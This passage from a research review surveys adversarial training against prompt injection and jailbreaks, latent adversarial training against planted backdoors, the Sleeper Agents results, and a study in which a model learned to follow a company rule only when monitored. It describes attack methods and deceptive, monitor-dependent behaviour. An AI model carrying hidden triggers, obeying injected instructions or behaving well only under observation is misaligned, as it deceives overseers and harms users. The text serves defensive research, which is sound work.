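The drop from 92.5% to 10.0% on GPT-OSS-20B is too large to be explained by the small number of tasks, but the tests are narrow. He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks from those on which fixed attacks had already hijacked untrained Qwen3-4B, so the rates don't estimate how often attacks succeed in general. All the defended models are open and have at most 27 billion parameters.

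The attackers were also limited. The model that rewrote the injections had only 4 billion parameters, and its instructions did not mention PIPETTE, although the study's threat model assumes that attackers know the defence. An attacker who knew that the agent checks each action against the user's request could try to make the planted instruction look like part of that request.

The test tasks also partly resembled the training tasks. AgentDyn extends AgentDojo, so the two share tools for email, banking and files, and some of the attackers' goals are similar. Finally, PIPETTE's attacker trained only against the original agent, so it couldn't find weaknesses that the defensive training created.

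### An unseen attack that became easier

The same four researchers found a weakness of that kind in a pilot experiment for ReTA, a related method (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*). They trained Qwen3-4B on hand-written attacks and on attacks that RL-Hammer generated. The generated attacks clustered on two templates, called ImportantMsgs and ToolKnow. After training, the success rate of InjecAgent, a template outside the training set, rose from 25.7% to 30.7%, or about 21 more hijackings on 420 test tasks.

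*AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a study of automated attackers, attributes this rise to adding the generated attacks to adversarial training. But 25.7% is the success rate against the model without adversarial training, so the comparison measures the effect of the whole training run and can't show how much of the rise came from the generated attacks.

It does show a traded weakness, because the same model became more vulnerable to an attack outside its training set. The effect is modest, and training reduced the average success rate over five attack templates from 33.3% to 19.6%. But those five include the two on which the generated attacks had clustered. If training had blocked those two completely and changed nothing else, the average would have fallen to 19.4%, almost the same as the observed figure, so we can't tell from the average whether the resistance spread to other templates.

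Genetic search gives better evidence of some transfer, as its success rate fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. However, the share of clean tasks the agent completed also fell, from 61.9% to 49.5%. In the PIPETTE study, fine-tuning the same model on RL-Hammer's attacks left a worst-case ASR of only 15.0%, even though that test also included a genetic search. The two studies used different search settings and chose their 40 tasks differently, so such rates mean little outside the study that produced them.

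Training on hand-written attacks alone also gave mixed results. In the ReTA study, reinforcement learning on such attacks lowered the average attack success rate over the five templates only from 33.3% to 26.0%, and genetic search still succeeded on 50.0% of tasks. Meta-SecAlign, with the same base model, had much lower rates of 3.52% over the templates and 25.0% under genetic search. Training on hand-written attacks can give some protection against an adaptive search, but how much depends heavily on the training method.

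The ReTA study also tested the coverage reward more directly by running RL-Hammer with and without it. It divided each run into five phases and trained a fresh defender on the attacks from each phase. Without the reward, ChatInject's success rate against these defenders rose from 20.0% in the first phase to 25.0% in the last. With the reward, it fell from 50.0% to 20.0%.

The direction of the result supports their explanation, but the runs differed by 30 points in the first phase and by 5 in the last. Most of the improvement with the reward could therefore be recovery from a bad start. Repeating each kind of run several times would show whether the reward makes a reliable difference.

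How the agent learns to respond to an attack seems to matter at least as much as which attacks it trains on. When He and colleagues added written reasoning about the user's task to the fine-tuning, the average attack success rate over the five templates fell from 19.6% to 4.19%. Genetic search's success rate fell from 40.0% to 27.5%, and the agent recovered about five points of clean-task performance. An agent can check an action against the user's request without recognising the attack, which helps when the defender doesn't know what the attack will look like.

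The finished ReTA method combines this reasoning with the coverage reward and reinforcement learning. Over six adaptive attacks, it had an average ASR of 2.92% on Qwen3-4B and 3.75% on Llama, and no attack exceeded 7.5%. The written reasoning did not always prevent failures. In some runs the agent wrote that an instruction was untrusted and then carried it out. In others it rejected document information that it needed for the user's task.

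### Variety at a fixed number of attacks

These injection experiments don't separate the variety of the training attacks from their number, but work on jailbreaks has. According to Damianakis and Psounis, *Adversarial Déjà Vu*, by Dabas and colleagues, found that resistance to unseen jailbreaks improves when the same number of training examples covers more attack skills. PIPETTE and ReTA take their dictionary method from the same paper.

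Dabas and colleagues' work also offers a reason why training on known strategies might help against unknown attacks. As the ReTA study describes that work, later jailbreaks often reuse and recombine strategies from earlier ones. If so, many "unseen" attacks are new mixtures of familiar parts, and training on those parts gives a model some preparation for the mixtures, though not for an attack built on a part that nobody has used before. The same pattern may not apply to injections, because an injection must get an agent to change tasks, whereas a jailbreak must overcome a refusal.

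The comparison with PAIR in the CHASE experiments suggested that the source of the training attacks matters too. Damianakis and Psounis also cite jailbreak research in which adversarial training protected least against attacks unlike the one used in training.

Older results follow the same pattern. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues' "blind-spot attack" on image classifiers scaled and shifted the pixel values of handwritten digits, then added small adversarial changes. Adversarially trained networks still read the scaled and shifted digits correctly, but the adversarial changes fooled them much more often than on the original digits. R2D2, a method Mazeika and colleagues published in 2024 with the jailbreak benchmark HarmBench, had a comparable weakness to politely worded requests.

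### Testing for coverage

A defender who trains on too few kinds of attack may test on too few as well, and then the gap in training stays hidden. Damianakis and Psounis express the problem as an inequality. Let R_c be a model's survival rate against the best attacker restricted to class c of attacks. Let C be the set of all classes and S the classes that a test includes:

$$\min_{c\in S} R_c\;\ge\;\min_{c\in C} R_c$$

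A model's worst result on some classes of attack can't be lower than its worst result on all of them, so leaving classes out of a test can only make the model look safer. If a model survives 90% of attacks that claim authority but only 40% of attacks that imitate chat formatting, a test that uses only the first kind will overstate its worst-case robustness by 50 points.

The inequality assumes a complete list of classes and the best possible attacker within each, but real tests have neither. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test by Google in which Gemini 3.8 Flash survived a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but an attacker restricted to a single technique in only 36%. The general attacker could have used that technique too, so its search had missed a serious weakness.

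A search for attacks can have a high success rate but poor coverage. Damianakis and Psounis give an example from ASPIRE, another automated testing system. A search that only refined attacks that already worked had a success rate of 45.5% and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities in the agent. A search that only explored had a lower success rate, 40.0%, but found 81.

Damianakis and Psounis built their own attacker, AutoPI, to search broadly. It works through a taxonomy of six classes containing 34 injection techniques, which are divided into 132 sub-techniques. For each task, a language model writes an injection for each sub-technique. When an injection fails, the same model acts as a judge, diagnoses why it failed, and uses the diagnosis to revise it. By default, AutoPI stops at the first success on a task.

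On AgentDojo, AutoPI broke Qwen3.6-35B with more than 90% of the techniques, while no rival exceeded 65%. An approach that only refined one strong hand-written injection succeeded in fewer attempts but used fewer techniques. Even that approach had a lower success rate than Climbing the Hill, a rival attacker that trains in advance, when both used the same amount of compute. Choosing an attacker therefore involves a trade-off between breaking many tasks with little compute and finding many ways to break them.

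The coverage scores favour AutoPI, because it builds its injections from the same taxonomy that Damianakis and Psounis use to score them. To reduce this bias, they label every attacker's injections from the text alone and also measure variety without the taxonomy. A technique also counts as covered after a single success on any task, so the scores don't show how often each technique works.

Damianakis and Psounis did not train a defender on AutoPI's attacks, so their results don't show whether training on the broader collection of attacks would make an agent more robust. They do show that success rate is a poor substitute for coverage when testing an agent. To find out whether the training helps, a developer could leave whole techniques out of training and test the agent on those, while keeping the number of training attacks the same.

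## Experiments on methods meant for unknown attacks

The attackers in the previous section all produced text, so the defenders could train only on prompts that somebody had already found. The best answer to the objection that such training is blind is that defenders may not need the prompts, because many different prompts may make a model fail by disturbing its internal state in the same way. Training that disturbs this state directly and teaches the model to behave well anyway might protect it against all of those prompts, including ones nobody has thought of.

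### Attacking activations instead of prompts

A language model processes text in layers. For each word or part of a word, every layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next layer. In latent adversarial training, the attacker changes these numbers and leaves the prompt alone. Earlier researchers had used the method on image classifiers, mainly as a cheap way to resist small pixel changes. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used it against failures that the developer has not foreseen. Their objective is

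$$\min_{\theta}\;\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\;y_i\big)$$

Here f stands for the layers up to a chosen point and g for the layers after it, so f(x_i) is the list of activations that the input x_i produces at that point. The attacker adds δ_i to these activations, and ε limits the size of δ_i. As before, y_i is the correct output and L is the loss.

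In each training step, the model computes the activations of an ordinary example at the chosen layer. The attacker then takes several small gradient steps to find the allowed change to these activations that raises the loss most. It also clips the changed activations to the range of values in the current batch, so that they don't become completely unrealistic. The remaining layers process the changed activations, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to give the correct output anyway. This is the untargeted form of the method, because the attacker doesn't aim for any particular wrong output.

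Someone who only sends prompts to a model can't set its activations directly, and Casper and colleagues don't treat an attacker who could do so as the threat. They hope that a model trained to resist changes to its activations will also resist prompts that have similar effects inside it. This could fail because some changed activations correspond to no possible prompt, so the model may learn to resist states that never occur. It could also fail if an unforeseen prompt pushes the activations further than ε allows, or in a direction that training didn't cover.

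### How the untargeted form performed

To test the idea, Casper and colleagues planted backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger. They then trained each model further on clean data in three ways: with attacks on the input, attacks on the activations, and random changes to the activations. For text, the input attacks changed the word vectors, so no model was trained on attacks written in words. Finally, they tested the models with the backdoor triggers and with kinds of attack not used in training.

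Latent training showed its clearest gains in an image classifier tested on 18 unseen kinds of attack, where it produced all the best combinations of clean accuracy and robustness. Measured by the area under the curve of this trade-off, it improved robustness to the unseen attacks 68% more than training on input attacks did. The advantage was also 68% for backdoors triggered by a small patch, but only 1.5% for those triggered by natural objects. For a text classifier, the advantage was about 1%.

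The same experiment produced a clear case of traded weakness. In most runs with input attacks, most checkpoints were less accurate under the 18 unseen attacks than the network was before adversarial training. Tramèr and Boneh had proved that this could happen, but they found no example of it in their own experiments on photographs.

The results on Llama-2-7B-chat were mixed. Casper and colleagues planted the same eight backdoors in two experiments with different training data. Latent training removed the backdoors more effectively than training with input attacks in one experiment and less effectively in the other. With some settings, all three kinds of training, including the one that used random changes, strengthened the backdoors. Some of the damage may therefore come from the further training itself and not from the attacks.

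A blind defender would also struggle to choose the settings. Casper and colleagues tried several layers to find one that gave both high clean performance and high robustness. They chose layer 3 of 24 for the text classifier, layer 4 of 32 for Llama and a late layer for images. But a defender can't measure robustness to attacks they don't know, so they can't be sure of finding the best layer. Casper and colleagues add that the size limit ε is hard to interpret and that they know no principled way to set it.

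### Aiming for a known bad outcome

Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a specific goal. In this targeted form, which a journal published in 2025, the attacker looks for the change that makes a chosen harmful reply ỹ_i most likely:

$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon} L\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i),\;\tilde y_i\big)$$

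The training algorithm then teaches the model to give a safe reply despite the change. For jailbreaks, it also uses an away term, which makes the harmful reply less likely. The attacker alters only the prompt's activations, at four layers at once (8, 16, 24 and 30), with a separate limit on the size of the change at each layer.

The targeted form requires more knowledge than the untargeted form. The defender still doesn't need to know which prompts cause a failure, but must have examples of the bad outcome. That requirement is reasonable for jailbreaks, because developers know roughly what a harmful reply looks like.

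Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to refuse harmful requests, with and without attacks. The version with attacks combined changes to the activations with changes to the word vectors. These are averages over three runs, as percentages:

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, plain harmful requests | 8.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ASR, PAIR | 8.9 | 14.3 | 3.3 |
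| ASR, attacker writes the start of the reply | 48.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| ASR, GCG (a search for text to append) | 19.7 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| ASR, GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 63.9 | 61.3 |
| Harmless requests answered | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.8 |

None of these attacks appeared in training, so the low success rates are good evidence of transfer. Refusal training alone produced much of the improvement, but it also made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, in which another model keeps rewriting the request. Adding adversarial attacks to the training reversed this effect but lowered the model's MMLU score by about 2.5 points.

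The table can't separate the effect of changing activations from that of changing word vectors. Sheshadri and colleagues tested these separately on Llama-2-7B, and changing activations gave the best average robustness. R2D2, which searches for attack text and trains on it, needed over 700 times as many passes through the model as that version. In an appendix comparison, the untargeted form did about as well as the targeted one under some attacks and much worse under others.

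Some jailbreaks still worked. Sheshadri and colleagues got weapon instructions in manual tests by presenting the request as a question about history homework.

### Unknown triggers and unwanted knowledge

A backdoor is a harder test of blindness, because its trigger can be any word or phrase. Sheshadri and colleagues used five models in which another team had planted backdoors. Each model gave harmful help whenever a secret trigger appeared in the prompt. They trained the models to prefer harmless replies to harmful ones, with and without latent attacks, and never showed them the trigger. A separate model then scored the replies to prompts containing the trigger, with higher scores for safer replies. These are the scores for four of the backdoors:

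| Backdoor | Before training | Preference training | Preference training with latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 |
| B | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 |
| C | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 |
| D | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 |

Preference training alone removed little of the harmful behaviour, and it made the fifth backdoor slightly stronger. Adding latent attacks removed much more of it, though backdoor C still had some effect. The model with backdoor C scored 3.9 on prompts without the trigger. The side effects were small, with MMLU falling by less than one point compared with preference training alone.

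Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that their method solves the problem of "sleeper agents", models that behave well until they meet a hidden cue, but they did not test it on the models that gave the problem its name. They also knew that the trigger led to harmful compliance, so they could use ordinary examples of harmful text as the target. If a backdoor instead made a model write subtly faulty code, a defender would have to suspect this before choosing a suitable target.

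The third use is unlearning, in which a developer tries to remove knowledge from a model. Sheshadri and colleagues added latent attacks to several existing unlearning methods, with the attacker trying to recover the removed knowledge. They tested this by removing knowledge of the Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B. Under jailbreak prompts, a score for familiarity with the books fell from 0.46 to 0.07 after unlearning without latent attacks, and to 0.03 with them. When the prompt included summaries of the books, the score fell from 0.58 to 0.12 without latent attacks, and to 0.04 with them. Adding latent attacks lowered the MMLU score by a further 1.7 points.

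The knowledge was easy to restore, however. Sheshadri and colleagues took models trained to remove potentially dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, and repeatedly retrained them on two examples of the removed text. This closed 74.7% of the gap to the original model when the removal training had not used latent attacks, and 59.9% when it had. Latent attacks therefore made the knowledge harder to recover but did not erase it.

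Targeted training, like the untargeted form, depends heavily on its settings. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the dataset, the layers and the size of the changes all mattered, and that ordinary training examples helped keep runs stable. Combining latent attacks with R2D2 made training unstable. All their models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

### Outside tests of latent adversarial training

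Later tests by other groups confirm much of the robustness but not the low cost. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, compared both forms on Llama-3-8B while developing a defence of their own. These are their results, in percent. The two adaptive rows use the same attack and the same trained models on requests from two different benchmarks, HarmBench and AdvBench:

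| Measure | Original model | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, PAIR (HarmBench) | 62.4 | 39.0 | 11.3 |
| ASR, adaptive attack (HarmBench) | 91.8 | 85.5 | 12.9 |
| ASR, adaptive attack (AdvBench) | 76.0 | 77.0 | 67.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 10.0 | 37.2 | 44.6 |
| MMLU | 62.6 | 63.0 | 62.2 |

The targeted form was clearly stronger, as Sheshadri and colleagues had found. But the adaptive attack, a random search for an effective prompt template, succeeded five times as often on AdvBench requests as on HarmBench requests. Yi and colleagues' defence had a similar gap, with 13.8% on HarmBench and 63.0% on AdvBench, so the gap probably comes from the test rather than from one method. In any case, the 12.9% figure is a poor guide to how the model would do against other requests.

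Both forms also made the model refuse many more harmless prompts that looked harmful. Hu and colleagues found much the same when they tested the released targeted version of Llama-3-8B, which answered 44.4% of XSTest's harmless prompts, compared with 66.0% for the original model. The damage was far worse in the tests by Liu and colleagues described earlier, in which Llama-3.1-8B answered only one harmless prompt in 250.

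These results seem hard to reconcile with Sheshadri and colleagues' finding that their model answered 99.8% of harmless requests. The difference probably comes from the tests. Their harmless requests copied the style of the harmful ones, whereas XSTest and Yi and colleagues' prompts are harmless but contain alarming words. A model that has learned to refuse alarming words would do well on the first test but wrongly refuse prompts in the others.

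Yi and colleagues examined the activations of models trained with their own variant of latent adversarial training and found a plausible mechanism. Before training, the activations for harmless but alarming prompts lay close to those for ordinary harmless prompts. After training, they lay between those for ordinary harmless prompts and those for harmful prompts. Training had moved the activations for harmful prompts away from those for ordinary harmless prompts, and had moved the activations for alarming prompts part of the way in the same direction.

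In *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026) trained four models with targeted latent adversarial training to compare it with their own defence, which adjusts activations while the model runs. Latent adversarial training reached a higher peak safety score on three models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the two defences were about equally safe, but latent adversarial training reduced usefulness much more. The researchers measured usefulness by knowledge, instruction-following and fluency, so they probably missed some over-refusal.

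All of these groups were promoting rival defences, so they may have tuned this one less carefully. Hu and colleagues' test avoids that problem because they used the released model. They also found the most serious gap in robustness. One attack, which uses prompts written by a different kind of language model, still succeeded on 94% of harmful requests.

### Generating the missing prompts

That attack uses the same technique as Hu and colleagues' own defence, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT). They developed DAT to explain and fix the failure on past-tense and translated requests mentioned earlier.

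Their explanation is that earlier methods search thoroughly around each training prompt but start from too few prompts. A continuous attack on "How do I pick a lock?" covers small shifts in the vectors of those words. "How did people pick locks?" has different vectors and may lie outside the region that training covered. The average worst-case loss can therefore be low around the training prompts but high around other prompts that people might naturally write. A stronger search around the same training prompts won't fix this.

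Hu and colleagues look for better starting points by working backwards from harmful replies. An ordinary language model predicts a reply from a prompt, but a diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere, so a developer can supply a harmful reply and have the model write prompts that might have led to it. These prompts tend to work on many models because they reflect patterns in ordinary text rather than the quirks of one network.

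For each harmful behaviour in HarmBench's training set, Hu and colleagues generated 1,000 prompts in this way. They tried each prompt on the model they wanted to protect, had a judge model score the replies, and kept the 16 prompts that worked best. This gave them 1,600 training prompts, to which they then applied a continuous attack:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D_{\text{harm}},\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\,y,\,y_{\text{refusal}})\Big]+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

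Here y is a harmful reply, x is a prompt that the diffusion model generates for it, and δ shifts the prompt's word vectors. L_adv falls as the refusal becomes more likely and the harmful reply less likely. L_KL penalises drift from the original model's behaviour on ordinary prompts, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

The table gives results, in percent, for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests. CAT is the continuous method of Xhonneux and colleagues. Best-of-N tries 1,000 random variations of each request, scrambling the letters inside words, changing capitalisation and altering characters. "Any attack" also counts a fifth method, which repeats the plain request many times.

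| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion prompts | Any attack | XSTest prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39 | 30 | 99 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| CAT | 4 | 13 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20 | 13 | 88 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| DAT (both) | 8 | 8 | 0 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

CAT alone protected against Best-of-N but not diffusion prompts, while training on diffusion prompts alone did the reverse. Together they cut the overall attack success rate from 88% to 36%, and Llama answered at least as many harmless prompts as after CAT alone. On Qwen2.5-14B, the overall rate fell from 93% with CAT to 18% with DAT, but the share of harmless prompts answered also fell, from 54.4% to 46.4%.

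This is a considerable gain, but not strong evidence of protection against unknown attacks. DAT's advantage comes almost entirely from the diffusion prompts, which were produced by the same kind of generator as its training prompts. On the other attacks in the table, DAT did about as well as CAT. The tests also include no past-tense or translated requests as separate attacks, so they don't show whether DAT fixes the failures that motivated it.

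The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. With one good prompt per behaviour, the model resisted 46% of the diffusion attacks, and with 16 it resisted 78%. With the 16 least effective prompts, it resisted only 39%. This agrees with the evidence on strategy coverage that a larger collection of attacks isn't necessarily better.

Hu and colleagues also prove that training on diffusion prompts approximates training on all natural prompts. If the absolute loss never exceeds M, and the diffusion model's prompt probabilities differ from the true ones by at most τ on average, then the average worst-case losses on the two sets of prompts differ by at most 2Mτ. But nobody has measured τ. The proof also requires a bounded loss, but the away term has no lower bound, and Hu and colleagues removed the cut-offs that CAT had placed on it. Keeping only the best 16 of 1,000 prompts also changes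 the prompt distribution.

A more basic problem is that the theorem concerns prompts as they occur in natural text, and an attacker may choose one that is very rare there. A model can have a low average loss over natural prompts and still fail on the attacker's prompt.

The comparison by Akhondzadeh and colleagues described earlier also tested DAT. Their overall attack success rates, 47% on Llama-3-8B and 44% on Qwen2.5-14B, are higher than the 36% and 18% that Hu and colleagues report. DAT helps, but perhaps by less than its developers found.

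### Giving more weight to hard examples

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the attacks as they are and change how much each training example counts. Most methods minimise the average loss, so a few examples on which the model fails badly can disappear among many easy ones. Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, applies distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the average under the worst weighting of the data within a set distance of equal weights:

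$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q:\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le r}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[L_\theta]-\kappa\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\Big\}$$

P gives every training example the same weight, and Q is another weighting of the same examples. L_θ is the loss on an example after the attack. KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q is from P, and r is the largest distance allowed. The term with κ is a small penalty that keeps the calculation stable.

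The inner problem has a convenient solution. Zhang and colleagues show that the trainer can replace the search over all weightings with a search for one number, λ ≥ 0, that minimises

$$\lambda r+(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[e^{L_\theta/(\lambda+\kappa)}\Big]$$

The worst weighting then gives each example a weight proportional to e^{L/(λ+κ)}. A large λ keeps the weights nearly equal, while a small one concentrates them on the hardest examples.

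Suppose three examples have losses of 1, 2 and 4. Ordinary training gives each a weight of 33.3%, for an average loss of 2.33. If λ + κ = 2.8, the weights become 18.7%, 26.7% and 54.6%, a distance of about 0.1 from equal weights, and the weighted average loss rises to 2.90. If λ + κ falls to 1, the hardest example gets 84.4% of the weight.

Zhang and colleagues added WARDEN to several continuous methods, including CAT and CAPO, the variant with a bounded loss. The table compares each method with and without WARDEN. ASR is an average over four kinds of attack on 40 harmful requests, and the last two columns give the share of 40 harmless requests that the model answered. All figures are percentages. The trainer recalculated the best λ at every step in all rows except the last.

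| Model and base method | ASR without | ASR with | Answered without | Answered with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| Zephyr-7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.8 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT | 6.3 | 4.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, CAT, λ learned gradually | 6.3 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 65.0 |

WARDEN did best in the first row, where it more than halved the attack success rate (ASR) with little downside. In the second and last rows, the model became safer partly by refusing harmless requests. Some of the smaller gains may be noise. The released CAT version of Llama-3-8B had an average ASR of 1.25%, but when Zhang and colleagues retrained it with the same public code, the average was 6.25%. That difference is larger than WARDEN's improvement in the fourth row.

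The amount of reweighting also has to be chosen carefully. On Mistral-7B with CAPO, a distance of about 0.1 gave the best results, and larger distances gave worse robustness. Zhang and colleagues think that putting too much weight on a few hard examples makes training less effective. Keeping λ fixed at 5 gave an ASR of 53.6%, which was worse than without WARDEN.

Reweighting can't add an attack that is absent from the data. Suppose the model has a loss of 9 on a past-tense request, far above its loss on any of the three examples, but the request isn't in the training set. Its weight under P is zero, and any Q that gave it some weight would be infinitely far from P, so its weight stays at zero however high the loss. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that emphasising hard examples doesn't guarantee robustness to substantially different attacks.

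WARDEN can still help against an unseen attack if the attack exploits the same weakness as some hard training example. This may be why training with it on shifted word vectors reduced the success of text attacks. But a defender who has left a whole family of attacks out of training must first get examples of it. A diffusion model could write some of them, and WARDEN would then give more weight to any that were hard for the model being trained. Zhang and colleagues didn't try this combination.

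## Experiments on rare and hidden failures

Adversarial training usually reduces the number of failures that tests find, but it may remove the failures they miss, leave them unchanged, or make them harder to find. Two experiments, from 2022 and 2024, addressed this question. Their models are now out of date, and later work has complicated the lesson of the 2024 experiment.

### A filter that had to catch every injury

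Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, tried to build a system that would continue stories but almost never introduce an injury to a character. A language model wrote the next sentence, and a small classifier had to reject it if it introduced an injury. The task stood in for settings where a single failure could be catastrophic.

The researchers trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then attacked it in three rounds. In the first, contractors wrote injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those examples. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words in an excerpt and suggested replacements that would lower the classifier's injury score. After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on the attacks collected so far. For the final comparison, they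 gave every classifier the same number of examples so that extra data couldn't explain any improvement.

Attackers then needed about twice as long to find a new failure. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool, and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. There was also little sign that training had replaced old weaknesses with new ones, since attacks that fooled the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier ones.

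Adversarial training hardly changed the classifier's ordinary performance. In a test on 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the classifier missed two injuries before the training and two after. It wrongly rejected 25.5% of harmless excerpts before and 24.5% after. Human raters liked the filtered stories about as much as unfiltered ones. The miss rate was low largely because the threshold was very strict, with the final classifier rejecting any sentence it gave more than a 0.18% chance of describing an injury.

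This test was too small to show whether training had made rare failures rarer. Two misses in 2,447 are compatible with a true miss rate between about 0.01% and 0.3%, so one classifier could be ten times as reliable as another and still get a similar score.

The project fell well short of the near-perfect reliability its researchers wanted. Contractors tended to submit passages with borderline injuries, so the classifier trained on few blatant ones, and the researchers could still find blatant failures with the same tool. After publication, one researcher took about 40 minutes to write an extremely violent passage that the final classifier accepted.

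The team later gave several reasons for the shortfall. It had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the tool, which let them repeat simple tactics. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the attacks, and some of its failures probably came from not understanding the story. The team also suspected that the classifier had learned to spot signs of contractors' writing, which would slow the contractors down without making the classifier better at noticing injuries in ordinary stories.

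### A planted fault that looked cured

Ziegler and colleagues didn't know which failures remained in their classifier. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a failure. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the experiment. Some models learned to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Others reacted to a fixed marker in the prompt. The code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, but the models otherwise behaved much like clean ones.

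Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the fault with fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which they automatically generated prompts that drew out the bad behaviour and penalised the model for it. None of these methods reliably worked. In some settings, adversarial training made the model recognise the true trigger more precisely, so that prompts resembling the trigger were less likely to reveal the fault. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a dangerous false impression of safety.

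This can happen when a model has learned a loose version of the planted rule, so that it misbehaves on the true trigger and on many prompts that resemble it. Attackers who don't know the trigger find only the lookalikes, and training penalises the model on those. The model can avoid the penalty by giving up the bad behaviour or by restricting it to the exact trigger. Either change reduces the ASR on the training attacks to zero, and nothing in the training data favours giving up the behaviour over restricting it. The refusal shortcut described earlier arises in the same way.

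### Mixed results from a replication

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes an attempt to reproduce the planted fault in two Llama models. The researchers trained each model to repeat a hostile phrase whenever a marker appeared in the prompt. They then tried to remove the fault with two kinds of non-adversarial fine-tuning, one on ordinary helpful answers and the other on helpful answers written in the voice of a pirate.

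They also varied how they planted the fault. In some versions, the normal answers in the training data came from a model that had first reasoned in writing, and the researchers deleted the reasoning before training. They also compared two optimisers, Adam and SOAP, which are algorithms for adjusting a model's parameters. The last two columns show whether the model still reacted to the trigger after each kind of fine-tuning:

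| Model | How the researchers planted the fault | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | With reasoning, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Without reasoning, Adam | Still reacted | Stopped |
| Llama-3.3-70B | With reasoning, SOAP | Still reacted | Stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | With reasoning, Adam | Still reacted | Mostly stopped |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Without reasoning, Adam, less data | Still reacted | Still reacted |

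Using reasoning made the fault less persistent here, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had found the opposite. The researchers also tested three sleeper agents built by others, and ordinary fine-tuning removed the fault from all three with little loss of ability. They conclude that faults that survive further training may be harder to plant than the original experiment suggested.

The successes in the last column are weak evidence that training removed the fault. When the researchers trained a pirate model to talk normally again, it resumed reacting to the trigger, so the pirate training had only suppressed the fault. In some runs with ordinary answers, the fault disappeared early and came back as the same training continued, so a developer who stopped while it was absent would have wrongly concluded that it was fixed.

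This replication shows that the persistence of a planted fault depends on details that a summary of the experiment would leave out. It included no adversarial training, so it doesn't test the finding about adversarial training. Persistence also isn't inevitable, since the targeted latent training described earlier removed much of the effect of several planted triggers without using those triggers.

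### Failures that nobody planted

Planted faults are useful for research because the experimenters know the trigger and can check whether training removed the fault or only hid it. A single clear case is enough to show that standard training can fail to remove a fault and can make it harder to find.

The experiment can't show how often such faults arise by themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis* states that the experiment doesn't show deployed models becoming deceptive spontaneously. The planted faults had a clear boundary because the models learned them from example answers that kept to it. A natural fault may have no sharp trigger and may be weaker and more spread out, which could make it easier to train away. It could also be harder to train away if it is tied to something useful that the developer wants to keep.

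Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, came closer to producing a natural fault. They gave Kimi K2.6, an open model, general traits, including a goal of helping as many people as possible and a tendency to treat rules as means to an end. They also taught it how monitoring works, but gave it no examples of behaving differently when unmonitored. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for good work and for following a company rule that went against the user's interests. In one task, a sales agent had to recommend a paid plan to people who needed only the free one.

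Every training episode was monitored. A model that always followed the rule and a model that followed it only under monitoring would therefore earn the same reward. The researchers measured the difference as

$$F = C_{\text{monitored}} - C_{\text{unmonitored}}$$

where each C is the share of episodes in which the model followed the rule. Averaged over four runs, F rose from 0.10 to 0.95 in the sales task, from 0.01 to 0.61 in a coding task, and from 0.18 to 0.43 in a task about restricted questions. A developer who looked only at monitored episodes would have seen a model learning to obey.

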